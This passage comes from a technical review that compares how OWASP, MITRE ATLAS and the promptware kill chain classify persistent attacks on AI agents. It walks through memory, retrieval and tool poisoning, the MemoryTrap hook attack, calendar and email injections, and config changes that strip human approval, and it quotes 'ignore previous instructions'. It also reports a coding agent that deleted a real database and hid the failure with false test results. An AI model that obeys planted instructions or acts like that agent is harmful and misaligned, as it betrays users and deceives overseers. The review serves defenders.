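ASI01, goal hijack, is the entry closest to ASI06. The guide's version, T6, covers attackers who change an agent's plans or aims, often through prompt injection. Suppose an email makes an agent search for confidential files instead of summarising the inbox. This is a goal hijack, but there is little reason to add ASI06 if nothing from the attack remains afterwards. If the agent also saves the instruction and repeats the search the next day, both entries fit. T6 also includes attackers who slowly add small sub-goals to an agent's plan, which probably requires some kind of storage.

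ASI08, cascading failures, covers errors that spread through automated systems and grow more damaging as they spread. The draft of ASI06 also lists cascading failure as an example, in which one poisoned memory passes from agent to agent. The two entries are easier to tell apart by the repairs they require. Cleaning the first agent's memory deals with the source, but the other agents may already have acted on the false information or saved it.

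TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines rogue agents (ASI10) as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Memory poisoning could produce such an agent, and the draft of ASI06 mentions a poisoned model that takes on a malicious persona. But an agent can also go rogue without a poisoned memory or an attacker.

OWASP's example for ASI10 is a failure at Replit, whose coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The December 2025 version of the guide also includes a Replit incident, but lists it under supply chain attacks. There, OWASP attributes the incident to poor separation between testing and live systems, among other causes, and mentions no outside adversary. Neither placement is unreasonable, but a company that counted incidents by OWASP entry could get different totals depending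 on which document it used.

### MemoryTrap, a case for two entries

ASI04 is the supply chain entry, and an attack called MemoryTrap shows how it can combine with ASI06. MemoryTrap exploits a weakness that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the attack, a developer copies a software project and asks the agent for help. The agent suggests installing the packages the project needs from npm, a public source of JavaScript code. The developer agrees, and a malicious payload reaches files outside the project.

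OWASP's co-lead, who took part in the research, says the payload got into the agent's persistent memory and its global settings for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points as the agent works. The payload also influenced the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as especially trustworthy. Its effects could continue in other projects and after the computer restarted.

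The co-lead classifies MemoryTrap as ASI06. ASI04 fits too, because the attack arrived through a software dependency, and the guide's supply chain threat, T17, expressly includes libraries and tools. Each entry leads to different work:

| Part of the attack | OWASP entry | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| A project leads the agent to suggest a malicious package | ASI04 | Check the package, or install it in an isolated environment |
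| The payload writes to memory and standing instructions | ASI06 | Restrict who can write there, and restore a clean copy |
| The payload changes the hooks | ASI06, according to the co-lead | Inspect the settings and remove the added scripts |

A developer who used only ASI04 might delete the project and the package and assume the problem was over, without cleaning the memory. If they used only ASI06, they might clean the memory and then reinstall the package.

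Hooks fit least well under "memory poisoning". A hook is a script that the software runs, so it resembles the scheduled tasks in ATT&CK more than a false fact in an assistant's notes. The co-lead's reason for including hooks is that they, like memory and local settings, are part of the environment an agent trusts. This grouping makes sense for someone designing an agent, but the person cleaning the computer would need a more specific description than "memory poisoning".

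After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic released version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, which removed user memories from the system prompt. This weakened that attack route but didn't delete memories an attacker had already written, and a developer who had been attacked would still need to check the hooks.

### OWASP's placements together

OWASP made some of the placements below, and others follow from its definitions. The last column takes the scope of ASI06 from the draft.

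| Attack | 2025 list for language models | Guide to agent threats | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | LLM04 | Refers readers to LLM04 | ASI04, if it arrives in a supplier's model |
| Backdoor in a model's weights | LLM04; also LLM03 if a supplier provided the model | T17, if it arrives in a component | ASI04, on the same condition |
| Feedback poisoning | LLM04, if the feedback is used for fine-tuning | T6 is closest | Outside ASI06 if it changes only the weights |
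| Retrieval poisoning | LLM08; LLM04 also fits | Refers readers to LLM08; also an example under T2 | ASI06 |
| Memory poisoning | LLM01 for the injection | T1; also examples under T2 and T5 | ASI06 |

The guide is inconsistent about supply chains. According to its introduction, OWASP has not added a supply chain threat because LLM03 already covers the subject, but the table that follows includes T17, supply chain compromise. The introduction probably dates from the earlier version. Anyone citing the guide for a placement should give the version number.

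### The 2026 edition

OWASP released a new list for language models in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that contributors compared the community's vote with 7,714 real incidents, the first time OWASP had used such data for this list. The ranking was still based on the vote, which differed from the incident data in several places. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the two matched most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, which rose from sixth place to third.

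Incident records are a useful check on expert opinion, but they probably undercount lasting attacks on memory. A database theft is likely to be reported, but an attack that makes an assistant favour one supplier for months may not be, because nobody has noticed it.

Prompt injection stayed first. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks right after excessive agency, followed by data and model poisoning, with vector and embedding weaknesses near the end. If the risks are listed by rank, "LLM04" meant data and model poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain risks in 2026. Readers could look up the wrong entry if a report gives the number without the year.

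OWASP released the agentic list in December 2025, although its full title includes the year 2026. OWASP's new list for language models links to the agentic list, NIST, MITRE ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. OWASP has also released a separate "crosswalk" to help organisations connect its guidance with other frameworks. Its guide to agent threats had already cited NIST's work as a source and referred readers to ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy for general threats, although the guide's December 2025 version still names the earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy.

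These links help a developer find related advice, but they don't make the categories equivalent. For example, the 2025 version of LLM04 covers both training data and embedding data, while NIST classifies tampering with a retrieval collection as indirect prompt injection during deployment. A link from LLM04 to NIST's data poisoning class would therefore be correct for training data but misleading for retrieval collections.

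## ATLAS adds techniques for agents, 2025 to 2026

MITRE was adding agent techniques to the Persistence column of ATLAS while OWASP was preparing its guidance on agents. Release 2026.07 lists nine techniques in that column, and only Manipulate AI Model and Training Data Poisoning predate 2025. The other seven concern what a language model or agent reads and uses after training, such as documents, saved memories, settings and tools. The new entries explicitly cover memory poisoning and retrieval poisoning, but they also stretch the tactic to include changes that may last only one conversation.

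### From two techniques to nine

MITRE created the ATLAS entries for RAG Poisoning and LLM Prompt Self-Replication in March 2025. An adversary can use either technique by planting text, without access to the model's training. The text can keep working as long as it stays where a model will read it.

In September 2025 MITRE added AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration, part of a set of agent techniques it developed with the security company Zenity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in ATLAS at that point. The same release introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that somebody has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident.

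ATLAS added two more persistence techniques that autumn: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application in October and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning in November. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight, and looked for the techniques that adversaries rely on most. The entry for AI Agent Tool Poisoning is dated seven weeks later. A related entry lists OpenClaw's tool hub as a place adversaries can distribute poisoned tools.

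Zenity, which sells agent security, also contributed to the first ATLAS update of 2026. The company argues that older threat models don't fully account for agents that call tools and fetch data on their own. It has a commercial interest in that argument, so the evidence ratings are a useful check on how far each new entry is based on real attacks.

MITRE (2026) now releases ATLAS monthly. Some placements may have changed since July, and an analyst who cites one should give the release number.

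| Persistence technique in release 2026.07 | Entry created | Second tactic | Evidence | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | May 2021 | AI Attack Staging | Realized | Poison AI Model; Modify AI Model Architecture; Embed Malware; Modify Prompt Construction Logic |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | May 2021 | None | Realized | None |
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) | March 2025 | None | Demonstrated | None |
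| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | March 2025 | None | Demonstrated | None |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | September 2025 | None | Demonstrated | Memory; Thread |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | September 2025 | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | None |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | October 2025 | Initial Access | Demonstrated | None |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | November 2025 | None | Feasible | None |
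| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | March 2026 | None | Realized | Definition and Instructions; Implementation; Runtime Response |

MITRE rates three of the nine techniques as Realized, but within Manipulate AI Model only the sub-technique Embed Malware has that rating, and within AI Agent Tool Poisoning only Implementation does. Both involve malicious code that runs like ordinary software, so much of the record of real attacks comes from the techniques most like older malware. MITRE rates Memory as Demonstrated. That fits Microsoft's evidence, which showed that companies tried to plant memories but not how often they succeeded. The ratings don't measure how long a change lasted.

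The column also has no technique for regaining access through an account, which is the most obvious example of persistence in an ordinary network. ATLAS has an entry called Valid Accounts, for adversaries who log in with real credentials, but MITRE places it under Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. An analyst who found a hidden account on the server that runs a model would have to use ATT&CK for that step. All nine ATLAS techniques in the column leave behind altered data, text, settings or software, so the column focuses more on lasting effects than on regaining access.

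### Altered models and training data

Manipulate AI Model covers changes to a model or the files that come with it. An adversary might adjust the weights, insert a small extra network that controls the output for chosen inputs, or hide malicious code in the model file.

In July 2026 MITRE added the sub-technique Modify Prompt Construction Logic. The software that runs a language model uses a template to arrange the contents of the context window, and this template often comes in the same file as the model. An adversary who edits the template can make it insert a hidden instruction whenever a chosen phrase appears. To a user this looks like a backdoor in the weights, but the weights are unchanged. Replacing the template would remove the problem, but retraining the model while keeping the template would not.

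MITRE revised the entry for Training Data Poisoning on 31 July 2026, and it now includes manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes". False upvotes like those in Hillel and colleagues' experiment therefore come under Training Data Poisoning, and so under Persistence, even though the adversary is only a user of a released product. The attack is hard for NIST to classify because it is unclear whether it belongs to deployment or training. ATLAS avoids this problem because it assigns techniques to tactics instead of stages.

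The revised entry also notes that the behaviour may remain in the model after the poisoned data is gone. This matters for feedback because a product team might delete all the ratings from a group of fraudulent accounts and still be running a model that learned from them.

Poisoning could once have fitted several tactics, depending on the adversary's goal. MITRE now has separate entries for many of the steps in such an attack. For example, an adversary might put doctored pictures of machine parts online, and a manufacturer might train an inspection model on them. Putting the pictures online is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (Resource Development), the manufacturer's download is AI Supply Chain Compromise (Initial Access), and the corruption of the model's training is Training Data Poisoning (Persistence). If the model's failures then make the manufacturer lose confidence in it, an analyst can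 add Erode AI Model Integrity (Impact).

This is easier to apply than choosing one tactic based on an unknown motive. But it means Training Data Poisoning always carries the Persistence label, because MITRE assigns it no other tactic. An attack meant only to get one faulty batch past inspection gets the same label as one meant to exploit the model for years.

### Text and data that wait for a model

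ATLAS classifies retrieval poisoning under RAG Poisoning. The adversary plants a document that may contain false information, instructions for the model, or both, and can word it to match a particular question.

Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application covers how such text gets into an organisation. Email, shared documents and support tickets all accept text from outsiders, which an AI system may read later. MITRE tags the technique as Initial Access because it gets the text in, and as Persistence because the text may stay for a long time and affect several users and tools. One malicious email can involve Prompt Infiltration when it reaches the inbox and RAG Poisoning when the retrieval system indexes it.

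AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning applies when an agent reaches false data through a tool that works properly, for instance by querying a database or a code repository. According to MITRE's July revision, if the agent reads the false data directly from a website that the adversary controls, the better match may be Drive-by Compromise, which serves only Initial Access.

That boundary can separate attacks with the same effect. Suppose a purchasing agent looks up the price of steel every morning. A false price in the company's own database comes under Persistence, but one on the adversary's website comes under Initial Access, even though the agent may read it just as often. The distinction is reasonable if a foothold has to be in a source that the victim controls or has connected to its systems, but it does not reliably indicate how long the agent will keep paying the wrong price.

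LLM Prompt Self-Replication is close to what NIST calls self-propagating injection, in which a model copies the malicious instruction into its output for other AI systems to read. MITRE lists the technique only under Persistence, but the spread also looks like Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving through the victim's AI environment. In AML.CS0066, a case study of attacks on ChatGPT, the assistant sends copies of the prompt to the victim's contacts. MITRE put that step under Lateral Movement by classifying it as AI Agent Tool Invocation, a technique that can serve that tactic. The choice of technique therefore affects whether a report shows that the attack spread.

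ATLAS classifies memory poisoning under Memory, a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning. The other sub-technique, Thread, covers malicious instructions that stay in a single conversation.

### Poisoned tools and changed settings

An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions. In the Definition and Instructions form of AI Agent Tool Poisoning, the adversary hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent's context may contain several tools' descriptions at once, so a malicious description can change how the agent uses a legitimate tool, even if the malicious tool never runs.

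In the Implementation form, the harm is in the tool's code. An email tool might send the user's message correctly and also send a hidden copy to the adversary. The model doesn't follow any malicious instruction, so a filter for prompt injection would not stop the theft. MITRE cites a report that a backdoored tool for the email service Postmark stole users' emails. Installed copies may keep working after the public listing disappears, much as a poisoned model keeps working after its training data is gone.

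The remaining form, Runtime Response, covers a malicious tool that puts instructions in its results. A single result may influence only one conversation, but the tool stays connected and can send more. If the tool runs on the adversary's server, it could also send different instructions each time, unlike a fixed false memory. That would give the adversary something close to lasting access, as long as the agent keeps calling the tool.

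Modify AI Agent Configuration is closer to the scheduled tasks in ATT&CK. The adversary edits the files that control how an agent works, and the change affects every agent that shares those files, including ones that start later. The adversary might rewrite the agent's standing instructions, redirect a tool or remove the requirement that a person approve certain actions. This technique is also the best ATLAS match for the changed hooks in MemoryTrap, which OWASP's co-lead grouped with memory. If a report listed both Memory and Modify AI Agent Configuration, the person cleaning the computer would know to check two places.

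Removing the approval requirement is one reason the technique also serves Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. ATLAS still had the single tactic in July. It therefore gives the same label to hiding an instruction and switching off a safeguard, although defenders have to look for different signs of each.

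### Lasting changes under other tactics

Several ATLAS techniques outside the Persistence column prepare, deliver or use the same changes:

| What the adversary does | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a doctored dataset, model or tool | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development |
| Writes content for a retrieval system to find | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development |
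| Gets a compromised component into the victim's system | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access |
| Hides a fake document inside an ordinary one | False RAG Entry Injection | Defense Evasion |
| Tells the model to act only after a later event | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Defense Evasion |
| Gets a model to treat text as instructions | LLM Prompt Injection | Execution |
| Controls a system through an agent on it | AI Agent | Command and Control |
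| Makes a model or a dataset less reliable | Erode AI Model Integrity; Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact |

Most of these placements follow from what the adversary is doing at that step. Writing a false document, for example, is preparation and has no effect on the victim until a retrieval system collects it. The placement is less obvious for False RAG Entry Injection, in which the adversary writes part of a document so that the model mistakes it for a separate search result. MITRE notes that this gets past monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting the false document directly. ATLAS places the technique only under Defense Evasion, even though being hard to delete helps a change last.

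Some of MITRE's case studies include a lasting change but no Persistence step. In AML.CS0064, an adversary edits the template in a legitimate model and publishes the result. The altered template could affect every later request that contains the trigger. MITRE divides the attack into 13 steps and classifies the edit as AI Attack Staging. In AML.CS0065, Unit 42 took over an abandoned account name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and uploaded a model with malicious code under a name that some cloud services still trusted. MITRE again classifies the altered model under AI Attack Staging.

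This is probably because in both cases the adversary altered the model before the victim had it. If an intruder had edited the same template on the victim's server, Persistence would have been the natural label. Still, searching the case studies for Persistence will miss some attacks with lasting results.

The Command and Control entry also helps analysts distinguish lasting access from lasting effect. According to MITRE, an adversary can use an injected prompt to make an agent fetch and carry out commands, and can keep control by changing the agent's context or configuration. An analyst can then record the saved instruction as Persistence and the channel for new commands as Command and Control. An assistant whose memory has only been altered to favour one company would be labelled Persistence alone. This test is incomplete because it would miss an adversary who regains access by triggering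 a backdoor.

### One conversation can count as persistence

An instruction planted in a thread lasts until the thread ends. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel with several members, where one person's message can influence how the agent later answers everyone else. The thread could stay open for months, through many restarts of the software.

In an ordinary chat, the user may close the thread after five minutes, and a new conversation starts without the malicious text. It is then hard to identify any interruption that the adversary's foothold has survived. Text injected through LLM Prompt Injection also normally stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation, but MITRE lists that technique under Execution.

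The placements are compatible if the labels describe separate events. Execution is when the model acts on the text, and Persistence is when the text remains available for later use. MITRE uses the labels this way in AML.CS0063. Researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject of an email, and the instructions entered the conversation when the user asked Google's Gemini assistant for a summary. The researchers wrote them to take effect only after the user sent a later reply, which could be as harmless as "Thanks." In one version, Gemini then operated the victim's connected windows, boiler or lights. MITRE classified Gemini's first reading of the instructions as Execution, their remaining in the conversation as Persistence, and Gemini's response to "Thanks" as Execution again.

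ATLAS case studies treat persistence inconsistently. In AML.CS0060, researchers persuaded Lenovo's customer-service chatbot to write a reply containing malicious web code. The reply stayed in the chat history, and when a human support worker opened the transcript, the code ran in the worker's browser and stole the cookie that kept them logged in. MITRE writes that the reply "persisted in the chat thread", but it puts the step under Execution and lists no Persistence step for the case.

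Gemini treated the stored text as instructions, whereas the support worker's browser ran the Lenovo reply as code. The sub-technique Thread covers changes in a model's behaviour, so it doesn't fit the Lenovo attack well. Still, both attacks depended on text that stayed in a conversation until somebody's next action triggered it. The Persistence label doesn't show whether a change survived a new session. To find out, an analyst has to check whether the text was in memory or only in the thread.

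### In the Copilot case, persistence comes first

AML.CS0059, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, raises a question about order. In the kill chain an intruder's code has to run before it can install anything. In the Copilot attack, the malicious email enters the retrieval database before Copilot has acted on a word of it:

| Order in the case study | What happens | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | The researchers send the email to a user's inbox | Initial Access |
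| Step 5 | Its ordinary business wording avoids suspicion | Defense Evasion |
| Step 6 | The retrieval system adds it to the database | Persistence |
| Step 7 | The user asks Copilot for something, and the hidden instruction takes effect | Execution |
| Step 8 | Copilot gathers sensitive information | Collection |

The order is possible because the retrieval system stores emails as part of its normal work, so nobody has to trick it into saving this one. The ChatGPT attacks of AML.CS0066 follow the more familiar order because the model decides what to write to memory. The assistant first follows the hidden instruction, which then makes it save a false memory. MITRE's sequences reflect this difference in how the two systems store data.

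Either order is allowed, since the tactics that ATLAS inherited from ATT&CK have no required sequence. But the Copilot case does not fit well with the definition of Persistence as keeping a foothold. At step 6 the adversary controls nothing and has only one email in a database. That email can influence Copilot only if the user asks a question that retrieves it, so it gives the adversary a chance of a foothold.

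The steps also cover only one later request. They show that the email could remain in place until the user made a request, but not that it kept affecting Copilot through a second request or an update. Yang and colleagues' experiments on agent memory are much better evidence of how long an attack's effects last.

The early placement matters to defenders because a poisoned document in a retrieval database, unlike a program that an intruder has installed, may not have affected anyone yet. They may still be able to delete it in time, and should check the retrieval records before concluding that Copilot leaked data.

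### Memory Hardening

ATLAS pairs its techniques with mitigations, and the one most directly concerned with saved text is Memory Hardening, AML.M0031. MITRE created it in October 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It covers saved preferences, summaries of conversations, stored chat history and records that an agent keeps of its own experience. MITRE recommends four kinds of control:

| Control | What the developer does |
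|---|---|
| Access | Checks who is reading or writing a memory, and limits them to the right user, agent and session |
| Policy | Limits the size of the memory and how often it changes, checks its integrity, and sets rules for keeping and deleting entries |
| Provenance | Records where each update came from and keeps earlier good versions, so that suspicious entries can go into quarantine or the memory can go back to an earlier state |
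| Monitoring | Reviews important reads and writes, and watches for unusually frequent changes or an agent that repeatedly updates its own memory |

Access control alone would probably not have stopped Unit 42's attack on the travel chatbot. The service that saved the poisoned summary had permission to save summaries, and it saved this one for the correct user. A record showing that part of the summary came from an unknown website would have been more useful.

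Monitoring an agent for repeated updates to its own memory addresses the spread of false memories that Yang and colleagues measured. But uncompromised agents also save records of their work. An alert based only on frequency could miss a slow attack or flag legitimate updates on a busy day.

MITRE names some software that can help, including OWASP's Agent Memory Guard and a Microsoft toolkit for governing agents. It also mentions that Mem0, one of the memory systems Yang and colleagues tested, can keep different users' memories apart. Separation would help against an attack like MINJA, which depends on a memory that many users share, but not against a false memory in the victim's own account. The entry gives no figures for how well these controls work.

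MITRE distinguishes these measures from guardrails, which examine text during a conversation. A guardrail might stop a malicious instruction before the agent saves it, but if it misses one, it can't restore an earlier version of the memory. The mitigation is therefore based on the assumption that some false memories will get through, which is reasonable given the experimental results.

A developer can test the controls with another mitigation, AI Red Team, which MITRE added in July 2026. Testers try to save harmless versions of malicious instructions in an agent's memory, settings and long conversations. They check whether users can see the entries, whether the entries expire and whether the developer can remove them. MITRE also tells testers to delete any instructions they planted, since the agent may otherwise keep following them after the exercise.

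## Other attack chains for AI, 2025 to 2026

An analyst can arrange ATLAS techniques in whatever order an attack used them. Some newer schemes for AI instead have a fixed sequence of steps, like Lockheed Martin's 2011 chain, and include persistence as a step. They differ from ATLAS, and from each other, on where persistence begins.

### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all name for attacks with several steps, of which the injection is only the first. They call the malicious input promptware. It can be text, an image or a sound that an attacker gives to an application built on a language model to cause harm through the application's permissions. They regard promptware as a new class of malware, written in ordinary language instead of code.

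Their first version, from January 2026, had five stages. The February revision has seven:

| Stage | What happens | In the January version? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Malicious text enters the context window through prompt injection | Yes |
| Privilege Escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do things that its training taught it to refuse | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what data, tools and connected services it can reach | No |
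| Persistence | The text stays in the application's memory or in a collection that it searches | Yes |
| Command and Control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the adversary | Only as a form of persistence |
| Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other users, devices or applications | Yes |
| Actions on Objective | The adversary steals data, moves money, runs code or causes some other harm | Yes |

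The January version described a channel for new commands as the most advanced form of persistence. Giving the channel its own stage separates lasting access from lasting effect, much as ATLAS did when it added Command and Control two years after Persistence. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the website Lawfare, explains that command and control relies on persistence, but that an attack can succeed without a command channel. The channel lets the attacker change the attack's aims after the injection.

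Reconnaissance can come later in an attack on an AI assistant than in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, where intruders research their target before sending anything. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may not know whether it can open files or operate a calendar, but can include instructions for the model to check and choose the next step accordingly. The attack can then continue without a person directing it.

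Promptware works through the inputs to a finished application, so the chain excludes training data poisoning, feedback poisoning and backdoors in a model's weights. Persistence in this chain means memory poisoning or retrieval poisoning, a much narrower category than the ATLAS tactic of the same name.

### How the planted text comes back

Nassi and colleagues classify persistence by what brings malicious text back into the context window. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text returns only when a search finds it. Their main example is Morris II, an experimental worm from 2024 that spread through email assistants. The adversary sends an email containing instructions, and the victim's mail system stores it. When the victim later asks the assistant to draft a message, the assistant retrieves the old email, follows the instructions and copies them into the new message. The next recipient's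 assistant can then do the same.

In retrieval-independent persistence, the application loads the text every time, whatever the user asks. For example, ChatGPT adds the false memory to each new conversation.

An attack is retrieval-dependent if the agent has to search for the planted memories, whatever type of store holds them. MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack that plants false experiences for an agent to learn from, is one example. A defender therefore needs to know how the application loads its memories as well as where it keeps them.

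Nassi and colleagues expect attacks that depend on retrieval to weaken over time, because search functions often favour recent material. Yang and colleagues' experiments partly support this: the attacks they measured faded except in Letta, which loads part of its memory in every session.

The January paper also goes too far in claiming that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees reactivation. Loading a memory guarantees only that the model receives the text, and in several experiments models received planted text without acting on it. The Lawfare essay overstates the damage in saying that a persistent attack compromises an application "for good", because a user who recognises a false memory can delete it.

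### Thirty-six cases

The February version applies the chain to 36 published studies and incidents. It is a survey, and its authors ran no new experiments for it. Their analysis gives these totals:

| Period | Cases | With persistence | With lateral movement | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 15 |

The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives at least 21 cases with four or more stages, while the totals above add up to 22. The analysis gives 18 cases with persistence, but only 17 are marked as such in the paper's list of individual cases. Of those 17, nine are retrieval-dependent and six are retrieval-independent. The other two are AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through stored software projects, and Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that lasts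 for one session.

Reprompt is an odd case to include, because the February version describes persistence as lasting across sessions. The ATLAS technique Thread has the same problem.

One of Nassi and colleagues' worked examples is AgentFlayer, an attack on the code editor Cursor. An attacker outside the company submits a support request with hidden instructions, and the company's software copies it into Jira, where its developers track their work. When a developer asks Cursor to summarise the open tickets, Cursor reads the instructions, searches for passwords and other credentials, and sends them to the attacker. Nassi and colleagues count the ticket's time in Jira as persistence.

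Under that rule, an attack can count as persistent simply because it arrived in something that people keep. The adversary did not have to trick Jira into storing the ticket, and the same is true of the email in the Copilot case. An instruction that an assistant writes into its own memory is stronger evidence of persistence, because the adversary has changed what the application keeps. The figure of 17 includes both kinds of attack.

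The number of stages in an attack is also easier to raise than it looks. A published attack usually has a way in and a result, which makes two stages. The January version gives "ignore previous instructions" as an early example of both prompt injection and jailbreaking, so one sentence can supply both Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. If the attack also sits in somebody's inbox for a day, that would add Persistence as a fourth stage. The paper distinguishes injection from jailbreaking by function, even when they happen together. Injection gets text into the context window, and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal. The distinction is fair, but it means that a four-stage attack need not have taken four separate actions.

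A bigger difficulty is that the cases are ones somebody thought worth publishing, and many are demonstrations by researchers. At least a dozen works in the paper's reference list are by Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the spyware attack on ChatGPT's memory. Nassi co-authored both attacks that the Lawfare essay uses as its main examples. Researchers have good reason to show how far an attack can go, while a thief who already has the data may see no point in making the attack spread.

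Some of the incidents in the paper involved real money. In 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, on the 482nd attempt. Incidents like this show that attackers can profit from manipulating an agent, but they provide little evidence of how often attackers establish persistence.

The paper's totals support a weaker claim than its conclusion that persistence and lateral movement have become standard parts of these attacks. The share of cases with persistence rose from 50% in 2024 to 57% in 2025 and 2026, and the share with at least four stages rose from 58% to 71%. With so few cases, changing three choices about what to include could remove either increase. The totals are better evidence that researchers can combine these steps against working products.

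### Remote control is rare

Only two of the 36 cases have command and control that works through prompts. In Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration of October 2024, a saved memory contained an instruction to keep checking a web page for new commands. In Reprompt, from January 2026, Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the adversary's server. This happened within one session, so an adversary can have temporary remote control without lasting access.

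In several other cases, the injected text makes an agent run code, and the code installs ordinary malware. Rehberger did this to Devin, a programming agent. The malware gives the adversary a channel for commands and a foothold on the computer, but Nassi and colleagues don't count either as part of the promptware, because both work without the language model.

This is a consistent rule for a study of promptware, but an awkward one. Under it, the survey doesn't count a program that survives a restart and accepts new commands as persistence, even though such a program meets ATT&CK's definition better than any false memory does. A company that suffered such an attack would have to clean both the computer and the assistant, and ATT&CK would be the more useful guide for cleaning the computer.

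### One calendar invitation, two placements

ATLAS and the promptware study both include the attack on Google's assistant through a calendar invitation, but they label different parts of it Persistence.

MITRE considers persistence to begin after Gemini has read the invitation, when the hidden instructions stay in the conversation until triggered by the user's next reply. Schneier and colleagues attribute persistence to the invitation itself, which remains in the user's calendar. Closing the conversation would therefore end the attack's persistence by MITRE's account but not by Schneier and colleagues', because the assistant could read the invitation again the next day.

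The two schemes also classify the delay until the user's next reply differently. Nassi and colleagues treat it as a jailbreaking method, and therefore as Privilege Escalation, because it gets around a limit on what the assistant may do immediately after reading untrusted text. A defender who read only the shared label might just end the conversation or just delete the invitation, but the safe course is to do both.

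The frameworks also classify self-replication differently. ATLAS lists it only under Persistence, while the promptware chain classifies Morris II's stored email as Persistence and its copying into new messages as Lateral Movement. The Lateral Movement label is useful because it makes clear that cleaning one mailbox won't be enough.

NVIDIA published another attack chain in 2025, with separate stages for "poison" and "persist". ATLAS combines the two by listing Training Data Poisoning and RAG Poisoning under Persistence. Separate stages let an analyst record that somebody planted malicious content without also claiming that it lasted. In the Copilot case, the analyst could count the email in the database as poisoning from the start and add persistence only after finding that it had affected more than one request.

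### ATT&CK's 2026 releases

MITRE has meanwhile been adding AI to ATT&CK, and version 19 came out on 28 April 2026. *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, describes new techniques for the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. In several of them, intruders use AI as a tool, for example by asking a public chatbot which technologies a company uses or by generating fake job advertisements, documents and voices. Another technique, hiding text in characters that don't appear on screen, can also be used to attack an AI system, since it can conceal a prompt injection in an email.

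Attackers use these techniques to prepare an attack, deceive people or hide something. None of them keeps an intruder in a system after a restart or password change, so they don't extend ATT&CK's idea of persistence to AI.

Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE describes its additions for company networks as "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled", and it also documents an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees counts nine additions, including AI prompt injection, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams. Prompt injection doesn't maintain access by itself, so it would be surprising to find it under Persistence. An injected instruction may create a lasting memory, but ATLAS treats that as a separate step, and ATT&CK would have the same reason to do so.

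The largest change in version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK was the split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The old tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques, according to the Italian trade publication Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Some were ways to hide, such as disguising a malicious program as part of the operating system, and others disabled security software. MITRE divided them because defenders had been trying to answer two different questions under one heading. Analysts have to look for unusual behaviour when an intruder is hiding and the security software still works, but if the intruder has switched the software off, somebody has to restore it.

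ATLAS release 2026.07 still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic, but MITRE's reasons for splitting it in ATT&CK would apply at least as well to Persistence in ATLAS, which combines lasting access with lasting effect. The main argument against splitting Persistence is the work of relabelling, since companies tie their detection rules and past reports to the existing tactics. Cyber Security 360 considered the ATT&CK change large enough to need a migration guide.

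### Assuming that the attacker gets in

In their promptware paper, Schneier and colleagues say that current technology offers no way to fix prompt injection, so defenders should assume that injections will sometimes succeed and try to stop the attack at a later stage. An assistant that can be tricked is a smaller risk if it has no memory, few tools and no contact with other systems.

For persistence, the February version reviews four main defences:

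| Defence | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-stream retrieval | The application searches for safety-critical instructions separately from general documents | Developers have to rebuild the search system, and poisoned text can still enter the general stream |
| User confirmation | A person approves each change to long-term memory | It interrupts the user, who may approve a bad entry by mistake |
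| Memory resetting | The system regularly replaces its running instances and storage keys | The application loses continuity between sessions |
| Dataset sanitization | Filters check content before it enters the collection or reaches the model | Developers have to update the filters as attackers change their wording |

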